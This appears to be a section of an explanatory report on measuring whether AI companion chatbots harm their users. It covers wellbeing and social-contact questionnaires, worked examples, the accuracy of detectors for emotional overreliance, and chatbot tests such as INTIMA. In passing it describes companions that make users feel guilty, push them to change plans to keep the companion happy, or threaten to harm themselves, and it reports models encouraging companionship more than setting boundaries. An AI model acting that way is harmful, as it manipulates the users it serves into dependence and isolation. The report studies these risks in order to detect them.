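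Part of neuroticism's lead probably comes from overlap between the questions, since people who say they are often upset will tend to say they are lonely too. The link between social network size and loneliness is harder to explain this way, because network size largely measures how many people someone sees and can turn to. A user's opinion of a chatbot contains little information about that. Asking about the companion may be enough to predict whether someone will still like it next month, but asking about their friends is probably more useful for predicting how lonely they will be.

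## How to assess a user's wellbeing with an AI companion

To judge whether a companion is good for a particular user, an assessor has to find out whether the user's life is getting better or worse and whether the companion is part of the reason. Questions about the companion help mainly with the second part, so the procedure in the table starts with the user's wellbeing and contact with other people.

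Researchers have studied these measures separately but have not tested them in this combination. The warning signs are judgment calls that a study would have to check.

| Measure | What to ask | How often | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | The WHO-5 and the short loneliness scale | Every two weeks, starting before use if possible | The average WHO-5 score falls by 10 points or more |
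| Time with other people | Hours spent in person with friends and family last week; whom they asked for help; whether they accepted their last invitation | Monthly | Hours fall by a third for two months, or they turn down invitations to chat |
| Quality of alternatives | How good an evening would be with friends or family, on another app, or alone, each rated separately | Every three months | The rating for friends and family falls |
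| Commitment | How much they want the relationship to last, and how satisfied they are | Every three months | Commitment holds steady while satisfaction drops |
| Enjoyment and wanting | How much they enjoyed the week's chats, and how strong the urge to chat was | Weekly | The urge grows for a month while enjoyment falls |
| Responsiveness | How well the companion understood them, asked the day after a chat; whether they told anyone else about the problem | Monthly | They feel understood but have stopped confiding in people |
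| Pressure from the companion | Whether it made them feel guilty; what they did to avoid upsetting it | Monthly, and after big updates | They change plans to keep it happy |
| Ability to stop | Whether they tried to cut down, what happened, and what they have given up to chat | Every three months | They tried and failed, or are losing sleep or missing work |

The first two rows also work for people like Elif, who saw less of her mother because of an AI she had no relationship with. The other six suggest how a companion might be causing a problem. Adding all eight into one score would be a mistake, because when a user adores the companion, high marks for feeling understood could offset the loss of friends in the total.

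### How big a change has to be

People's scores move around even when nothing in their lives has changed. Statisticians describe how free a score is from this noise with its reliability, r, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (none). In 95% of cases, noise alone will change a score by less than

1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − r)

The six wellbeing questions in *Living with AI Companions* had a reliability of about 0.89 in the second survey. If the WHO-5 is equally reliable and has a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives a threshold of 18 points, so a 14-point drop from 60 to 46 between two questionnaires could be measurement error.

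Averaging four questionnaires at the start of the period and four at the end halves the noise, to about 9 points, which is why users are asked every two weeks and the warning is set at 10 points. Even a 10-point threshold may be too sensitive, because the 0.89 reliability figure reflects how well answers to the different questions agree on one occasion and doesn't account for an ordinary bad fortnight.

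### Two users with the same satisfaction and commitment

Nadia and Owen, from the earlier example, each get outcomes worth 6 from their companions and expect 4, so each has a satisfaction score of 2. Suppose that after six months Nadia has invested 4 points in her companion, while Owen has invested nothing because his app is free and keeps no memories. The scores in the table are invented. "Start" means just before they got the companion or, for questions about the companion itself, the first month.

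| | Nadia, start | Nadia, six months | Owen, start | Owen, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (average WHO-5) | 60 | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Hours a week with friends and family | 9 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Value of best alternative | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Commitment | 1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Enjoyment of chats (0–10) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Urge to chat (0–10) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Feeling understood (1–7) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
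| Told a person about their latest problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed plans to avoid upsetting the companion | No | No | No | Twice |
| Attempt to take a week's break | Not tried | Managed it | Not tried | Lasted two days |

At six months, Nadia and Owen are equally satisfied with their AI companions, equally committed to them, and feel equally well understood. But Nadia became more committed because she put more into the relationship, while Owen became more committed because he lost touch with his friends, even though he values his companion the same as he did at the start.

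Nadia's companion doesn't seem to be harming her. Owen's companion probably is harming him, because his wellbeing has fallen by 14 points and he spends seven fewer hours a week with people he used to value more than the companion.

The judgment depends mostly on how Owen's time with other people has changed since he got the companion. Suppose he had just moved to a new city when he got it, and started with three hours a week with other people, a best alternative worth 1 and a WHO-5 score of 34. His answers at six months could be the same, but his WHO-5 score would have risen by 12 points. His trouble taking a break would still deserve attention, but taking the companion away could easily make his life worse.

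The reason Owen's hours fell also matters. If he turned down invitations in order to chat, the companion is a likely cause. If his two closest friends moved abroad, he might have been even lonelier without it. A second, planned break from the companion could help to distinguish these explanations. If he sees his friends again and feels better, that supports the first, though he might make a special effort because he knows it's a test. A break would be a bad idea if he were in crisis and had nobody else to talk to.

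### Questionnaires about the relationship

Many existing tools are human relationship scales with the wording changed. *Tailored to you* (2026), for example, used the same overlapping circles as Sahandi and Banks to measure how close participants felt to a chatbot. The measure takes seconds to complete, but a user can feel very close to a companion that is harming them.

Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, built a scale specifically for AI companions. Users rated 44 statements beginning "My connection with [companion's name]" in a survey that Sahandi and Banks later reanalysed. Banks kept the 12 statements that best captured companionship as an enriching exchange ("makes me better") and as a sense of being together ("involves mutual care").

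The scale is useful for describing what people get from a companion, but less useful for detecting harm. It defines companionship as a positive experience, and all 12 statements are positive. In the first sample, users who found the exchange more enriching were slightly less lonely (β = −0.17). When Banks repeated the survey with 249 new users, neither aspect was linked to loneliness.

### Measuring what users do

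Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, argue that researchers rely too much on what users say about their conversations. Their AI Relationship Process framework divides the growth of a relationship into four stages:

1. The chatbot has certain characteristics, such as humanlike language and constant availability.
2. The user perceives it as social, while still knowing that it is a machine.
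3. They communicate.
4. The user may become attached.

The framework measures the third stage from chat histories and usage logs. Breadth is the range of topics, depth is how personal the user gets, and frequency is how often and how long they chat. Quality is whether they treat the chatbot as a tool ("summarize the article") or as someone to be polite to.

Measures based on behaviour would avoid a serious problem with some questionnaires. One existing scale of social interaction with AI includes both "Interactions with my Replika are reciprocal and mutual" and "My Replika is like a friend". The second statement describes a bond, so a researcher who uses the scale to predict attachment is partly using attachment to predict itself. Rupprechter and colleagues report that behaviour-based measures reduced the link between interaction and attachment from 0.73 to 0.20, which lowers the variation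 explained from 53% to 4%.

The framework still needs testing, and it covers only attachment. Owen and a user who is thriving might both have logs of long, personal and polite conversations every night. Frequency is the most useful of the four for the procedure, because assessors can check the hours users report against their logs.

### Looking for overreliance in chats

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of trouble in the conversations. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. The behaviours include letting the AI judge one's feelings, calling it irreplaceable, and returning to it after trying to stop. The harms range from sadness and lost confidence to isolation and divorce.

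The researchers then applied both lists to chats that Character.AI and Replika users had donated. They removed transcripts that were purely role-play, which left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people coded each transcript, and a label counted only if most of them agreed. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

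At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% does not estimate how many users rely too much on a companion. The two most common behaviours, sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, made up 62% of all instances. Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself. The more worrying behaviours were rare. Only five messages suggested that a user had less need to talk to other people, and one described compulsively returning to the AI.

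The link between the behaviours and the harms is also partly circular, because "emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour, and "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms and make up about a fifth of those found. Some other cases are hard to blame on overreliance. For example, one man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He was understandably upset by the bad reply, which was the problem in this case.

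### How accurate the detectors were

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached an F1 of 0.70 and also did well on messages without the behaviour. No set-up found any cases of the other two, compulsive return and having less need to talk to others. These two are among the most important signs for the procedure to catch.

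The scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The researchers tried 24 set-ups for each behaviour and reported the best, using the same data to choose and score it. The detector for feeling less alone had a perfect score, but that behaviour occurred only seven times.

The test messages also contained a far higher share of real cases than ordinary chats do. One in five showed the behaviour being tested for, whereas emotional dependence appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages. The best detector for emotional dependence had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.78. In 10,000 ordinary messages, about 140 would show emotional dependence and the detector would find 108 of them. If it wrongly flagged messages at the same rate as in the test, it would also raise roughly 500 false alarms, so only 18% of its flags would be correct.

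That figure may be too pessimistic, because half of the messages without the behaviour were deliberately tricky, showing another of the 14 behaviours instead. If all the mistakes came from such messages, there would be about 85 false alarms and 56% of the flags would be correct, so a single flag would still be weak evidence about a user.

The chats were also too short to show much change over time. Among the 63 participants whose messages had usable timestamps, the typical history covered a couple of hours. A detector might flag Owen's statement that his companion is the only one who understands him, but one evening's chat wouldn't show that he used to have friends.

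### Testing the chatbot

Other tools assess the chatbot rather than the user. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote *INTIMA*, a test of 368 messages covering 31 behaviours that people describe in companion relationships, such as naming the AI or telling it they love it. They sent the messages to four language models and used a fifth to rate each reply for signs that it encouraged companionship or set boundaries.

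All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, though they seldom presented themselves as better than people. Their weaknesses differed. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed romantic feelings or friendship, but it and Google's Gemma 3 were the least likely to set boundaries when users described loneliness or distress.

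A reply can encourage companionship without harming the user. For example, Claude told someone with anxiety and depression that their feelings were valid, which many people would want to hear. INTIMA also uses only single messages, so it can't detect a companion that becomes clingy over several weeks.

Relying on one AI judge is another weakness. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three, and they gave three different ratings only 1.57% of the time, compared with the 22% expected if each had chosen at random among low, medium and high. This is reassuring about consistency, though three models can share the same bias.

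A test like INTIMA can help answer the procedure's question about pressure. A company could run it before each update to check whether the new version discourages people from leaving. If Nadia's and Owen's companions used the same model, the results would apply equally to both, so they couldn't show whether Nadia or Owen was worse off.

### Whether a question means the same about a chatbot

Psychologists developed many of these questions for couples, and the answers may mean something else when the partner is a chatbot. Suppose people's answers to a question depend on how cared for they feel:

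answer = starting point + slope × feeling + random error

For the statement "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way", the starting point might be 1 for spouses and 2 for chatbot users, because a chatbot always replies within seconds. If the slope is 0.9 in both groups, spouses who feel cared for at level 4 would answer 4.6 on average, while chatbot users at the same level would answer 5.6 and wrongly appear to feel more cared for.

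Measurement invariance means that questions relate to the underlying feeling in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test it in three steps, checking whether:

1. the same questions belong together in both groups
2. the slopes are equal, which they must be before researchers can compare how strongly the feeling is linked to something else, such as loneliness
3. the starting points are equal too, which they must be before researchers can compare averages

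At each step, researchers check whether treating the groups as equal makes the statistical model fit noticeably worse. A common threshold is a drop of 0.01 in a measure of fit called CFI. Hwang and colleagues used this threshold to compare different models of companionship. However, no one seems to have published a test of invariance between couples and companion users.

The best reply to this objection is that the procedure compares Owen with himself six months earlier, so he doesn't need to answer like a husband. But his answers must mean the same thing each time. An update could change what "my companion" refers to, and researchers sometimes change the questions. *Living with AI Companions* asked people to pick one main reason for using chatbots in the first survey, but to rate several reasons in the second. The researchers acknowledge that this limits comparisons. The problem affects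 hours spent with friends much less.

### Where to set the cut-offs

Doctors can set a cut-off for a depression questionnaire by checking it against a clinical diagnosis. There is no such diagnosis for harm from an AI companion, so critics can fairly call any cut-off for that harm arbitrary.

Part of the answer is to judge the companion by outcomes that matter whatever their cause, such as low wellbeing or lost friendships. The cut-off can also depend on what happens next. If p is the probability that a user is being harmed, it makes sense to act when

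p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + benefit of being right)

Suppose helping someone who is being harmed does 9 points of good. If a friendly question does 1 point of harm by annoying a contented user, it is worth asking when the probability that the user is being harmed is above 10%. Cutting off access might do 27 points of harm to a contented user, so it would be worth doing only when that probability is above 75%. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify drastic ones.

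### Users who are content with less company

Some people like having one close friend and a chatbot, and an assessment that counts hours spent with other people could treat that preference as a problem. This matters most for people who have few other sources of support because of illness or where they live.

Comparing each user's social contact with their own starting point avoids many false warnings. Someone who has always seen friends for two hours a week, and still does, would not be flagged. Researchers could also ask users how much company they want, because loneliness is the gap between the contact people want and the contact they have.

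However, a companion could change what a person wants. Owen might say after six months that three hours with friends is plenty. If he wanted ten before he downloaded the app, he may have found a quieter life that suits him, or he may have got used to missing people. His wellbeing scores are the best available guide to which is true. If they don't fall over a year, it would be hard to justify telling him that three hours isn't enough.

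### What users leave out

People may hide how much they use a companion, especially if they are ashamed of it or their partner doesn't know. Concrete questions help, because "How many evenings did you chat last week?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Do you use it too much?" An assessor can also check the reported hours against usage logs and, if the user agrees, ask a friend whether they have been seeing the user less.

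Questionnaires can also miss problems that users are willing to admit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 young American adults who used general-purpose chatbots. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI but did not score as dependent on existing scales.

Participants in Milton and colleagues' study associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over to the chatbot, whereas many existing scales borrow from research on addiction. Milton and colleagues warn that this approach can make ordinary use look like an illness, and their results suggest that it can also overlook users' own concerns. It would be sensible to ask people whether they feel dependent, and then what they mean by it.

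### The privacy cost of reading chats

Companion chats can include sexual fantasies, suicidal thoughts and details about a spouse who never agreed to take part in research. Monitoring these chats for safety also creates a record that a company could sell or use to keep people chatting.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the risk by running the models on their own computers rather than sending the chats to an AI company. A companion app could go further by running the detector on the user's phone and showing the results only to the user.

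Most assessments don't need the chats. All eight measures rely on questions, and checking the hours requires only timestamps. The detectors raise many false alarms and missed two of the most important behaviours, so reading chats adds too little to be routine. It makes more sense when a user wants help with a particular exchange, such as a companion's threat to harm itself.

### What it would take to validate the procedure

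The procedure would have to predict something that simpler information could not. Lonely people tend to stay lonely, so a questionnaire that merely identifies lonely users would seem to predict the future quite well. A fair test would follow new users for a year and fit a model such as

wellbeing at 12 months = a + b₁ × wellbeing at 3 months + b₂ × starting loneliness + b₃ × hours of use + c × warning

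"Warning" is 1 for users the procedure flagged in the first three months and 0 for everyone else. The model includes wellbeing at three months because a fall in wellbeing can itself trigger a warning, and predicting that someone who already feels bad will keep feeling bad shouldn't count in the procedure's favor. If c is clearly negative, flagged users do worse than others who started out equally lonely, chat for as long and felt just as well at three months.

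If the full model explains half of the variation in wellbeing, about 400 people would have to finish the study to give it an 80% chance of detecting a warning sign that explains one extra percentage point. If 37% of participants returned, as in *Living with AI Companions*, the researchers would need to start with nearly 1,100 people.

Researchers would then have to repeat the test on new people, using the same questions and cut-offs. Liu and colleagues' model of loneliness has not passed such a test, because they built it and measured its fit on the same users. A result from one sample may not hold in another, as when the link with loneliness disappeared in Banks's second sample.

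Researchers should also report how often the warnings are right. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users get much worse over a year, and the procedure flags 200 users, including 60 of those 100. Then 30% of flagged users get much worse, compared with 5% of the others. By the earlier calculation, that would justify asking flagged users a friendly question but not cutting off their access.

Even accurate warnings wouldn't prove that companions caused the harm, since the flagged users' lives might have been about to get worse anyway. Researchers could test whether acting on a warning helps by telling a random half of flagged users what their answers showed and offering them help with cutting down or seeing friends. If that half were doing better than the other half six months later, the procedure would be worth using, even if researchers still didn't know how much of the original problem the companion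 had caused.
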